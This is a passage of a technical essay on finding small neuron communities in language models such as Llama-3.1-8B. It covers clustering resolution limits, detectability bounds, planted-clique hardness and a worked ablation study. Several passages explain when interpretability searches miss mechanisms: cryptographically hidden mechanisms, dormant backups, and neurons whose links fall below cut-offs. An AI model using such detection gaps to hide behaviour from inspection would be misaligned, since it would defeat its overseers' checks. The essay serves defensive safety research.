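A large comparison supports block models as a general choice, with some reservations. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset (2018), in *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure*, ran 16 algorithms on 572 real networks. They hid some of the links, used each algorithm to find communities in the rest, and measured how well those communities predicted the hidden links. Block models fitted by shortest description did best overall, but no method was best on every network, and some found ten times as many communities as others in the same data. The comparison left out hierarchical methods such as the nested model. Link prediction is also a weak test of whether a method finds small modules, because a module of six neurons has at most 15 internal links in a network of millions.

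### Clustering again inside each group

Re-clustering each group was one of Fortunato and Barthélemy's original suggestions, and it remains popular because it needs no new software. Lancichinetti and Fortunato later argued that it cannot reliably repair a modularity partition. Modularity splits some communities as well as merging others, and re-clustering within groups can only undo the merges. To repair the partition, the researcher would have to divide some groups and join others without knowing which.

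If the first round puts three of a small module's six neurons in one group and three in another, each second-round search can find at most a triangle, and no further round will reunite the halves. With CPM, re-clustering at the same γ is pointless, because by definition the groups are already the best partition of their own subgraphs. The researcher has to raise γ, and might as well do so on the whole graph, where the six neurons can still end up together. Re-clustering is worth the risk mainly when the full graph is too large to process repeatedly, or when the researcher wants to add links for one group that would take too long to compute for every neuron.

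### Letting groups overlap

All the methods so far put each neuron in only one group, whereas overlapping methods allow a neuron to be in several. Clique percolation, one of the simplest, finds every clique of k nodes and links two cliques if they share k − 1 nodes. A group consists of all the nodes in cliques that are linked directly or through other cliques.

Clique percolation with clique size k separates two ten-neuron cliques that share one neuron for any k from 3 to 10, and places the shared neuron in both. If the cliques share three neurons, they merge at k = 4 and separate from k = 5. But at k = 7, a six-neuron module disappears because it contains no clique of seven. The choice of k is therefore another resolution setting, and it is harder to choose when real modules have missing links. In a dense graph, chains of small cliques can also connect much of the network into one group.

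Peixoto describes a block model with overlapping groups, which can weigh the extra memberships against the longer description they require. This guards against assigning every neuron to several groups just because the method allows it, but makes the model harder to fit. Overlap also makes results harder to judge, because a neuron in five groups might have five functions or might be active so often that it has links throughout the network.

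### Looking for one group at a time

Lancichinetti and Fortunato suspect that any method which optimises one score over the whole graph will merge some communities and split others, and that local methods could avoid this more easily. A local method tests whether one set of nodes is a community, regardless of what happens elsewhere in the graph. OSLOM, for example, grows and trims a group according to how unlikely its links would be in a random graph. It clearly outperformed tuned modularity in their tests with widely varying community sizes, though it occasionally missed the right partition even when communities were well separated.

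A significance test has to allow for the huge number of groups it could have examined. The Llama graph contains about 10³¹ sets of six neurons. If its links were random, with an average of 50 per neuron, about 1,700 of these sets would have eight of their 15 possible links by chance. Only about 0.14 sets would be expected to have nine, and a complete clique, with all 15, would practically never occur. Six neurons with ten links among them would therefore be highly significant, but six with eight would not. Real neuron graphs are much less random, because two neurons that both link to a third are more likely to link to each other. Chance groups will therefore be denser, and a group will need more links to be significant.

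A simple rule can find small, dense groups. Gösgens and Dreveton (2025), in *Recovering Small Communities in the Planted Partition Model*, keep only the links that lie in at least two triangles, then return the connected pieces that remain. The rule doesn't require choosing γ or the number of groups. They proved that it recovers communities exactly down to a size of order log N, provided that the communities are dense enough and the links between them are sparse. For N = 458,752, the natural logarithm is about 13, but the proof doesn't fix the constant that multiplies it.

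In the Llama example, every link in a six-neuron clique lies in four triangles and survives. Of 11.5 million random links, only about 170 would survive. The rule is less suited to modules with many missing links. If six neurons have half of their possible links, a link between two of them lies in only one triangle on average, so the rule will probably break up the group. The rule also returns connected pieces, so it merges two modules that share even one neuron.

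Other local methods start from a chosen node and add neighbours as long as this improves the group's boundary, often measured by conductance, the share of the group's link ends that lead outside. *Streaming Local Community Detection through Approximate Conductance* (2021) does this for graphs too large to store, by estimating conductance from a sample of the links. It caps communities at 500 nodes, which would exclude the larger sets of neurons behind refusal. The cap reflects evidence from real networks. *Community Structure in Large Networks* (2008) found that compact communities reach only about 100 nodes, however large the network, and that bigger ones blend into their surroundings. If neuron graphs are similar, local methods should work best on modules of up to about 100 neurons, where modularity is weakest. This is only a reasonable guess, because the 2008 study looked at other kinds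 of network.

A local search from one neuron takes little compute, but covering a model means repeating the search from hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many of these searches will return nearly the same group. Local searches are most attractive when the researcher already has a few suspicious neurons to start from.

### Rare cell types as a comparison

Biologists face a similar problem when they look for rare cell types. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in many cells, link each cell to the cells with the most similar activity, and usually cluster the resulting graph with Louvain or Leiden. At ordinary settings, rare types often end up inside a larger cluster. Raising the resolution may separate them, but it also divides common types into groups that may reflect only small or temporary differences. Biologists therefore often cluster one part of the data again, or search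 directly for genes that are highly active in only a few cells.

Part of the difficulty comes from how the graph is built. If each cell links to its 20 nearest neighbours and a rare type has only ten cells in the sample, each of those ten must have at least 11 links to other types, even if the measurements are perfect. A graph that keeps every neuron's 20 strongest links has the same problem, since a neuron in a six-neuron module can have at most five links inside it. Keeping only links above a fixed strength avoids forcing these outside links, though neurons with only weak links may then drop out of the graph. Biologists can also add members to a rare type by collecting more cells, but running more prompts doesn't add neurons to a module.

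## When the graph does not hold enough information

A different score or a local search can recover a module that modularity has merged. Neither helps if the module's members link to each other only slightly more than to outsiders, because the links may then look much as they would without the module.

### The Kesten–Stigum bound

Theorists find out where recovery fails by generating graphs whose groups they already know. In the simplest stochastic block model, N nodes belong to K groups of equal size. Two nodes are linked with probability p_in if they are in the same group and with a lower probability p_out if they are not. The task is to recover the groups from the links alone.

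How hard this is depends on the average degree d and on a measure of signal strength:

λ = (p_in − p_out)/(p_in + (K − 1)p_out)

λ is 0 when the groups make no difference to the links and 1 when every link is internal. In between, the links behave as if each one stayed inside its group with probability λ and otherwise went to a random node. The internal share of a node's links is therefore λ + (1 − λ)/K.

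Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2013), in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks*, used methods from statistical physics to predict when recovery is feasible. For a fixed number of groups, efficient algorithms (those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of N) should do better than guessing if dλ² > 1, but not if dλ² < 1. The boundary, dλ² = 1, is called the Kesten–Stigum bound.

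The square in dλ² > 1 comes from comparing signal with noise. About d^t nodes lie t steps away from any given node. Since each link preserves the group with probability λ, these nodes include about (dλ)^t more members of the starting node's group than expected by chance. That count varies randomly by about √(d^t). The surplus grows faster than this variation only if dλ > √d, which is the same as dλ² > 1.

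Suppose a graph has 100 equal groups and an average degree of 50. The bound is at λ = 1/√50, or 0.141, which means that 15% of a node's links must stay inside its group. That is 7.5 links, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. A group whose members average five internal links is still below the bound, even though that is ten times as many as expected by chance.

*Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) states the bound in terms of group size. This leads to the rule that a typical node's links within its group must exceed the number expected by chance by more than the square root of the average degree.

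| Average degree | Surplus of internal links needed | Internal share needed with 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 15% |
| 500 | 22 | 5.4% |
| 5,000 | 71 | 2.4% |

A denser graph can make up for a weaker signal per link. But raising the average degree from 50 to 500 by keeping weaker connections helps only if λ stays above 32% of its earlier value.

A common test used four groups and an average degree of 16. Decelle and colleagues showed that, on large graphs of this kind, an algorithm can do better than guessing only if a node has more than seven internal links. Many researchers had expected success with anything above four, the number expected by chance. Just above the seven-link bound, an algorithm may place only slightly more nodes correctly than chance would, which is not enough to identify a module.

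### Possible in principle but not in practice

Below the bound, the graph may lack the information, or it may contain it in a form that nobody can extract in a reasonable time. For two groups, mathematicians have proved that the information is missing, so even an unlimited search does no better than guessing. *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (Chin, Mossel and colleagues, 2025) reports that with five or more groups, an exhaustive search can sometimes succeed below the bound. It also reports that if the number of groups grows with the graph, no method can recover a fixed share of the nodes when dλ < 1, but an exhaustive search can when dλ > 14.

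These results are for very large graphs, but they give a rough idea of the gap. With 100 groups and an average degree of 500, efficient methods need an internal share of at least 5.4%. Exhaustive search is guaranteed to work from 3.8%, and no method works below 1.2%. At an average degree of 50, no method works below 3%, and the guarantee for exhaustive search starts above the Kesten–Stigum bound, where efficient methods already work. Exhaustive search is infeasible in any case, because the number of ways to divide 458,752 neurons into 100 groups has more than 900,000 digits.

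No one has proved that every efficient algorithm fails in this gap. NP-hardness, the best-known kind of hardness result, concerns the worst possible graph rather than the typical ones considered here. As Li (2026) explains in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, researchers therefore either relate one such problem to another or show that a restricted class of algorithms fails.

The most popular restricted class is low-degree polynomials. These assign 1 to each link that is present and 0 to each that is absent, then multiply and add these numbers. The number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3, because each triangle is a product of three links. Polynomials of degree around log N can reproduce many of the best known methods, including many that use the eigenvectors of the graph's matrix. "Low-degree hardness" means that all polynomials up to somewhat above this degree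 fail. Chin and colleagues proved that below the Kesten–Stigum bound, in graphs with fewer than about √N groups, no such polynomial gives useful information about whether two nodes share a group.

Concluding from this that no efficient algorithm exists requires a further assumption, the low-degree conjecture. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), people use the name loosely for the belief that, for a certain class of problems, fast algorithms fail whenever low-degree polynomials do. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a precise version that linked the degree to the running time. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted the standard one. Mao built graphs in which any small set of links looks exactly like a series of coin tosses, so every low-degree polynomial fails. Yet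 a test based on the rank of a matrix distinguishes these graphs from random ones in time proportional to N², even after a small fraction of the links has changed at random.

Both refutations use graphs that have the algebraic structure of error-correcting codes. Ordinary community structure lacks this, and Chin and colleagues call the block model a core problem on which the low-degree method has a good record. Low-degree hardness is therefore fairly strong evidence that modules that arise in training are hard to find, but weaker evidence when someone has designed the graph.

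Long-held beliefs about hardness can also be wrong. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reports that OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which covers the period up to early October, lists no theoretical computer science result whose title concerns recovering planted groups.

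It can be much easier to tell that a graph has groups than to find them. In a block model, the expected number of triangles is about

(d³/6) × [1 + (K − 1)λ³]

With 100 groups, an average degree of 50 and λ = 0.1, dλ² is only 0.5. Yet the graph should have about 22,900 triangles, compared with 20,800 in a random graph, and chance variation is only about 140. Chin and colleagues proved that counting triangles works in general when the number of groups grows with the graph. Comparing a model with randomised graphs, as Filan and colleagues did, could similarly show that the model has structure that no known clustering method can locate.

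### Many small groups

In a graph of 458,752 neurons, √N is about 677. If the graph has more than √N groups, the average group has fewer than 677 neurons, and most modules in a search for small mechanisms would be smaller than that. Having this many groups helps, because the Kesten–Stigum bound no longer limits efficient methods above √N groups.

Suppose every neuron belongs to a group of ten and has 50 links, four of them inside the group. Then λ is about 0.08 and dλ² is 0.32, well below the bound. But each neuron links to nearly half of its group, so two linked members have a common neighbour inside the group about 83% of the time. For two linked neurons from different groups, the chance of a common neighbour is around 0.5%. Keeping only the links that lie in a triangle therefore preserves about 83% of the internal links, and about 93% of the remaining links are internal.

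This wouldn't work with 100 groups of about 4,600 neurons. At the bound, two linked neurons would share only 0.016 neighbours on average if they were in the same group, and 0.005 if they were in different groups. Nearly all links within groups wouldn't be part of any triangle, so an algorithm would have to combine weak evidence from many longer paths.

Chin and colleagues proved that efficient recovery below the old bound is possible in sparse graphs with many groups. Their algorithm counts paths between nodes that never turn straight back along the link they have just used. If K = N^χ, with χ between 1/2 and 1, the quantity that matters is no longer dλ² but

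dλ^(1/χ)

For groups of ten in the Llama graph, χ is 0.82, so the exponent of λ falls from 2 to 1.2. If the threshold were exactly 1, two internal links per neuron instead of seven would be enough at an average degree of 50.

However, the proof requires more than that, because dλ^(1/χ) must exceed (log d)² times an unknown constant. Even if that constant is 1, each neuron would need 19 internal links, but a neuron in a group of ten can have at most nine. The theorem describes what happens as graphs grow and guarantees nothing for this one, so the triangle calculation is a better guide.

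Chin and colleagues asked whether their new threshold was the true limit for efficient methods. Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities*, showed that low-degree polynomials fail below it at any density, up to logarithmic factors. They also found methods that succeed above it at many densities by counting how often a particular small pattern connects two nodes and grouping the nodes together if the count is high enough. Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)*, proved that such counts also work at the remaining densities covered by their conjecture.

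The best pattern depends on how dense the graph is, because chance copies of a simple pattern become common as the graph gets denser. For a graph of 458,752 nodes, the formulas suggest paths of four links at an average degree of about 26, paths of three links at 77, and common neighbours at 677. Cliques of four become the best pattern at about 2,500, and cliques of five at about 5,900. In between, the best pattern known is a ring of small sets of nodes, each fully linked to the next.

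Carpentier and colleagues conclude that the best methods at these intermediate densities seem unrelated to spectral clustering, which Filan and colleagues used on network weights. This favours local rules, such as Gösgens and Dreveton's triangle filter, for finding small modules, though a spectral method may be better for finding a few large groups.

### One small group in a random graph

Searching for a single dangerous mechanism resembles a different problem, that of finding one densely linked group in an otherwise random graph. Theorists call the group a planted clique if every pair of its members is linked, and a planted dense subgraph if links between its members are only more likely than links elsewhere in the graph.

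Whether anyone can find a planted clique depends on how many cliques of the same size occur by chance. In a random graph the size of the Llama graph, the expected number of six-node cliques is the number of six-node sets, about 10³¹, times the probability that all 15 links in a set are present.

| Average degree | Expected number of six-node cliques by chance |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 500 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
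| 5,000 | 47 |
| 229,000 (half of all possible links) | 4 × 10²⁶ |

At an average degree of 50, a six-neuron clique is therefore unmistakable. A laptop can find it by checking every pair of neighbours of every node, which takes about 560 million steps. Yet modularity would merge the same clique with a linked group of up to about 11,500 neurons, so a negative result from modularity is almost no evidence that such a clique doesn't exist.

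In the half-full graph, 4 × 10²⁶ other groups are equally good candidates, so no algorithm could pick out the clique from the links alone. A researcher could easily produce such a graph by accident by linking every pair of neurons with a positive correlation, since about half of all pairs might qualify.

A larger clique can be unique and still be too hard to find efficiently. By direct calculation, the largest chance clique in the half-full graph has about 31 nodes, so an exhaustive search could in principle identify one somewhat larger than that. Efficient methods need a much larger clique. Belonging to a clique of 40 gives a node about 20 extra links, but chance variation in its degree is around √N/2, or 339. Kunisky and Mao (2026) report in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm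 for cliques much smaller than √N.

A longer search can find somewhat smaller cliques. Kunisky and Mao developed faster methods for finding cliques whose size is a fixed fraction of √N. The table gives the running times of these methods for 458,752 nodes, leaving out constant factors.

| Clique size | Fraction of √N | Running time | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | 0.61 | N^2.00 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
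| 225 | 0.33 | N^2.37 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 103 | 0.15 | N^3.25 | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 51 | 0.08 | N^4.20 | 6 × 10²³ |

A large computer could find a clique of 225 nodes. Finding one of 103 would take an enormous amount of computation, and finding one of 51 is not realistic. The belief that much smaller cliques are hard to find is strong enough that *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) bases an encryption scheme partly on it. Cryptographic constructions can also hide a mechanism from any efficient inspection.

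Someone searching a language model can usually avoid the half-full graph by keeping only strong links. Suppose the link strengths between unrelated neurons follow a bell curve. Keeping only links more than 3.7 standard deviations above the average leaves about 50 per neuron. If the 15 links inside a six-neuron module average five standard deviations above, about 13 or 14 survive, and a local search will find the module. If they average three, only about four survive, too few for the search to find it. Thresholding can therefore help a local search detect a small module, although it can also bring back the resolution limit for modularity.

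Larger modules can be detected even when they are much fainter, because a method can add up the evidence from many links. In the planted submatrix problem, every pair of nodes has a random link strength, and the average is λ standard deviations higher for pairs inside one group. (This λ differs from the one in the block model.) Li gives low-degree evidence that efficient recovery of groups larger than √N requires λ times the group size to exceed roughly √N. A group of 5,000 neurons would then need a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations, and a group of 1,000 would need about 0.68.

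If the variation comes from a limited sample of prompts, using more can help. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard deviation and so doubles λ. A group of 1,000 with λ = 0.2 would need about 12 times as many prompts to reach 0.68, assuming the module is equally active in the new prompts. More prompts will not average out variation that reflects real differences between neurons.

### How real models differ

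None of these thresholds transfers directly to a language model. The least realistic assumption is that groups are equal in size, since modules may range from six neurons to several thousand. No single value of λ describes such a graph, and a small dense module can be easier to find than a large faint one. The equal-group model also gives every node the same expected degree, so an algorithm can't use the number of links to infer membership. It may be able to in a real model, where modules can differ in how many links their members have. But degrees also vary for reasons unrelated to modules, and Decelle and colleagues leave out networks in which a few nodes have a very large share of the links.

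The models also assume that, once the groups are fixed, each link is independent of the others. Links between neurons are dependent, so small cliques will occur by chance far more often than the table suggests. A six-neuron clique at an average degree of 50 could still be surprising, because the figure of 5 × 10⁻²⁹ is so small, but a looser group might not be. For a graph built from prompts, a researcher can get a more realistic baseline by shuffling which prompts each neuron is influential on, rebuilding the graph and counting the dense groups that appear. Shuffling preserves how often each neuron is influential but removes real dependence between neurons, so the baseline will still underestimate the number of dense groups that do not correspond to modules.

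For a safety search, the most important assumption is that the graph is the only evidence. A researcher can build several graphs of the same neurons and combine them. If L independent graphs have the same equal-sized groups, average degree d and signal strength λ, their union has an average degree of about Ld, and the Kesten–Stigum condition becomes Ldλ² > 1. Two graphs with dλ² = 0.6 would each be below the bound, but their union would be above it. Li also studies groups that differ somewhat from one graph to the next, which is closer to neural networks, where Lange and colleagues found that grouping neurons by response and by effect gives quite different results. Graphs built from the same prompts are also not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

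A researcher can also get more information from the model itself. If a few members of a module are already known, their links and activations can help identify others, and ablation can test a suspected group even when its links are too weak to stand out. The thresholds limit what can be inferred from one graph, but a module below them can still have a large, measurable effect on the model's output.

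## A worked case: neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for neuron communities, carrying out every step from building the graph to testing the groups by ablation. They state their cut-offs explicitly enough for a reader to calculate which mechanisms the search would have missed.

### From ten million prompts to a graph

Each prompt is a piece of text that stops partway, leaving the model to predict the next token. The first step was to score how much each MLP neuron influenced that prediction:

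score = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation at the last token, and p(ŷ) is the probability of ŷ, the model's most likely next token. Multiplying the activation by the derivative estimates the effect of switching the neuron off, as in the score that Orgad and colleagues used for weights. For each prompt, one forward and one backward pass give this score for all 458,752 neurons, whereas switching the neurons off in turn would take one run per neuron.

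For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer except the last two, where influence seemed to be spread over more neurons. This gave 150 neurons per prompt. For each pair of neurons, they counted the prompts on which both were kept, and they built the co-attribution graph from these counts.

Neurons that are often influential will share many prompts by chance. If two neurons make the top five on d₁ and d₂ of N prompts, independently of each other, they should share about d₁d₂/N. A z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count X lies above that:

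z = (X − d₁d₂/N) / √[(d₁d₂/N)(1 − d₁/N)(1 − d₂/N)]

This simple baseline can accept far too many links. In *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, Catalano and Mantegna (2026) linked organisms that share gene families. A test based on the baseline accepted 2,067 links, while a more careful shuffling method accepted only 882. The main cause was that some gene families occur in far more organisms than others. The equivalent here would be prompts with different numbers of influential neurons. Taking the top five neurons in every layer prevents this by giving each prompt the same number.

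Shilov and colleagues linked two neurons if they shared at least five prompts and had a z-score of at least 8. They used the z-score as the link's weight. With the formula above, z is the correlation between the two neurons' appearances in the top five, multiplied by √N. For ten million prompts, √N is 3,162, so a z-score of 8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.0025. Two neurons that always appear together score 3,162, whether they appear on five prompts or 5,000.

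They clustered the graph using the Leiden algorithm and the constant Potts model. Because the links have weights, γ is an average z-score. Adding a neuron to a group improves the clustering score only if its links to the members average more than γ, counting missing links as zero. The six values they used, from 32 to 1,024, correspond to average correlations of about 0.01 to 0.32, though the same γ would correspond to a different correlation if the number of prompts changed. After clustering, they removed 17 "always on" neurons that made the top five on more than 20% of prompts, discarded groups of more than 128 neurons, and pooled the remaining groups.

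### Testing whether a group does the work

Shilov and colleagues tested the groups on another ten million prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much an ablation changed the model's next-token probabilities. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If the model had been certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.2 would mean its probability had fallen to 82%, and 0.7 would mean it had fallen to 50%.

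A group is necessary on a prompt if switching it off causes a divergence of at least 0.7. It is sufficient if switching off all the other MLP neurons in its layers, apart from the always-on ones, causes a divergence of at most 0.2. Any group would pass the sufficiency test in a layer that contributes nothing to the prediction, so the third test is to switch off the group along with the rest of its layers, which must cause a divergence of at least 0.7.

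Shilov and colleagues tested each group on every combination of the layers where it has neurons, and called a prompt "explained" if the group passed all three tests on at least one combination. Attention and the MLP blocks in all other layers keep working during the tests. So in an explained prompt, a small group accounts for what at least one MLP block contributes, which is much less than accounting for the whole prediction.

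### Six neurons for "an"

The group that promotes words beginning with a vowel passed on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of those ended in the article "an". To check how often "an" depends on the group, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. They focused on the group's six neurons in layers 2 to 14.

| Switched off in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
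|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Everything except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's probability initially averaged 0.57, so removing the six neurons eliminates most of it. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers are enough to keep the prediction nearly unchanged on most of these prompts. The exceptions include set phrases such as "to give you an example", where the model predicts the right word without the group.

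The six neurons can largely replace each other. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group passed, switched off all other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, and tried all 64 subsets of the group.

| Members still active | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
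| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

Someone who switched off neurons one at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. Removing the members in layers 5 and 14 together still falls just short of the 0.7 threshold for necessity, so a search by ablation would have to test sets of three, and the six layers alone contain about 10¹⁴ of these. The co-attribution graph avoids this search because the six neurons can all rank highly on the same prompts even though each is replaceable.

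Other groups are far less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. An ablation search would find that neuron easily.

Redundancy is harder to handle when the substitute does nothing until needed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied three attention heads that help the small model GPT-2 complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference in log-odds between the two names, is normally 2.57. Switching off the three heads lowers it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over.

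Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part under any score that measures one part at a time in the intact model. Shilov and colleagues' influence score is such a score, so dormant backups would never enter their graph. Passing the necessity test rules out a complete backup for a group on that prompt, but a group that has one would fail the test and look unimportant.

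Gong and colleagues propose removing the known parts first and then looking for parts whose ablation has become more damaging. This separated the eight backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. A candidate group from clustering could serve as the known parts. Some compensation doesn't involve backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes part of the compensation to LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before each block.

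### A check against known addition neurons

Shilov and colleagues tested whether their influence score picks out the right neurons by comparing it with an earlier result on the same model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) had found 28 neurons in layer 18 that Llama-3.1-8B uses for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month is six months after August. They first located the part of the residual stream that carries the answer, then selected the neurons that write mainly to it. Switching off these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

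Shilov and colleagues ran 256 prompts of each type and listed the 40 neurons in layer 18 with the highest average influence.

| Type of question | Known neurons | Among the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Hours | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Months | 16 | 13 (81%) |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 (93%) |

A random 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would contain 0.08 of the 28 on average, so the score clearly works, but it missed 11 of the 28 even on prompts chosen to use them. Feucht and colleagues' list is also an imperfect standard, because they think it may lack some neurons that deal with larger numbers.

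This check covers only the first step of the search. The graph uses the top five neurons in a layer on each prompt, not the top 40 on average, so no prompt can include more than five of the 28. The clustering produced a working addition group, but it has only eight neurons, in layers 18 and 19, so at least 20 of the 28 must be elsewhere or missing.

Some splitting may be correct, because Feucht and colleagues found that the 28 neurons divide into smaller sets, each of which tracks the sum in a different cycle. Two of the neurons, for example, respond to whether the sum is odd or even. A search can therefore find a real part of a mechanism but miss most of it. For a safety search, finding one part may be enough to flag the mechanism, but switching off that part might not disable it.

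### What each resolution found

Shilov and colleagues also tested directly how much the choice of resolution matters. They clustered the same graph at 14 values of γ, from 0.25 to 2,048, and ran the same tests on each clustering. For each number of γ values, they then found the combination that explained the most held-out prompts.

| Values of γ | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| 256 | 5.74% |
| 128 and 512 | 8.13% |
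| 128, 256 and 512 | 9.03% |
| The same three and 1,024 | 9.66% |
| The same four and 64 | 10.13% |
| The same five and 32 | 10.28% |
| All 14 | 10.37% |

Clustering once, even at the best γ, reached only 55% of the prompts that all 14 settings reached together. The best pair of settings doesn't include that γ, because two settings on either side of it complement each other better. Choosing the six settings on the original prompts gave the same six as choosing them on the held-out prompts.

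The levelling-off after six settings is weaker evidence about rare mechanisms. The eight settings that Shilov and colleagues dropped add 0.09 percentage points, or about 8,000 of the 8.9 million prompts in this comparison. A mechanism active on 100 of those prompts would add 0.001 points, too little to show up in the table. Keeping all 14 settings makes sense in a search for rare behaviour, since the extra runs take little compute. The lowest values of γ also had less chance to contribute, because they tend to produce large groups, which the 128-neuron limit removes.

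Much of the coverage comes from very small groups. Groups of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on about 6.7% of prompts, and at least eight layers on 2.5%. When groups could have up to the full limit of 128 neurons, a single group explained at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least 12 on 3.3%.

Some of the successes are probably accidental. In a separate run on one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between groups at random, keeping each group's size and its number of neurons in every layer. The shuffled groups explained 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. One reason may be that there were so many chances to pass. A group with neurons in 12 layers can pass on any of 4,095 combinations of layers, and there were thousands of groups. A shuffled group might also pass because it happens to contain one very influential neuron.

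The difference is large enough to show that the clustering found real structure. It also means that passing on a handful of prompts is weak evidence for any one group. The "an" group is convincing because it passed on thousands of prompts, nearly all ending in the same word. A rarely used mechanism can't accumulate that many consistent passes from ordinary text.

The same run compared ways of choosing the influential neurons. Groups found by ranking neurons on activation alone explained between 2.5% and 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Groups found using the derivative alone explained 6.31%. Links based on influence were therefore much better than links based on activity for finding groups that affect the next token.

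### Mechanisms that the cut-offs exclude

We can use the z-score to work out how a rarely used mechanism would appear in the graph. Suppose a group of neurons all reach the top five on the same 100 of the ten million prompts, and on no others. Any two of them would be expected to share 0.001 prompts by chance but actually share 100, which gives a z-score of about 3,160.

Now suppose that each of those neurons also makes the top five on many other prompts, independently of the other neurons. The mechanism still appears on the same 100 prompts and may have the same effect on the output, but the links between its neurons weaken.

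| Prompts on which each neuron makes the top five | Shared prompts expected by chance | z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 3,160 | Strong link, at every γ |
| 3,500 | 1.2 | 90 | Strong enough to form a group at γ = 32 or 64 |
| 20,000 | 40 | 16 | Link, but too weak to form a group even at γ = 32 |
| 40,000 | 160 | 7.9 | No link |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3 | No link |

As a rule of thumb, a mechanism's links survive the cut-off of 8 if its neurons make the top five on at most about 400 times as many prompts as the mechanism uses. For these links alone to form a group at γ = 32, the ratio must be at most about 100. The second limit matters more in practice, because a link is of little use if the clustering doesn't group the neurons it connects.

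Each layer has 50 million top-five places divided among 14,336 neurons, so the average neuron makes the top five on about 3,500 prompts. At most 500 neurons in a layer can reach 100,000 prompts, so the last row of the table describes a small minority. But a newly trained behaviour could well depend on those neurons if, as Shone and Dunlap concluded, fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already have.

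One frequently active neuron doesn't ruin the other neurons' links. If one neuron is active on 100,000 prompts and another only on the mechanism's 100, their z-score is still about 100. A few neurons that are active only on the mechanism's prompts could therefore keep a group together at γ = 32, and they would form their own group at higher γ. The mechanism disappears completely only when all its neurons are also active on many other prompts.

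The minimum of five shared prompts is a separate obstacle, and it affects dedicated neurons too. In *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010) test each link against chance and make the test stricter in proportion to the number of pairs. This graph has about 92 billion pairs. If the chance of any false link in the whole graph is held to 1%, two neurons that each make the top five on 100 prompts need to share only four prompts to be linked. Two average neurons need to share 17, whereas the cut-offs of Shilov and colleagues require 11. The Shilov cut-offs are thus slightly too strict for the rarest neurons and rather lenient for ordinary ones. The leniency does little harm, because very few chance links would reach the average of 32 shared prompts required even at the lowest γ.

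The mixture of texts can also create links between neurons by itself. About 2.5 million of the prompts came from mathematical web pages. If two neurons each make the top five on 40,000 of those prompts and no others, they would share 640 prompts even with no other connection, compared with 160 expected across the whole collection. That gives a z-score of 38, enough to put them in the same group at γ = 32. The ablation tests are meant to detect groups like this, though the shuffled baseline suggests that they won't detect all of them.

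Adding more prompts of the same kind raises the z-score slowly. For the neurons in the last row of the table, collecting 100 million prompts instead of ten million would raise it from about 3 to about 10. Adding just 10,000 prompts that trigger the mechanism would raise it to about 290, but the researcher must know or guess what sort of text triggers the mechanism.

### What the prompts left out

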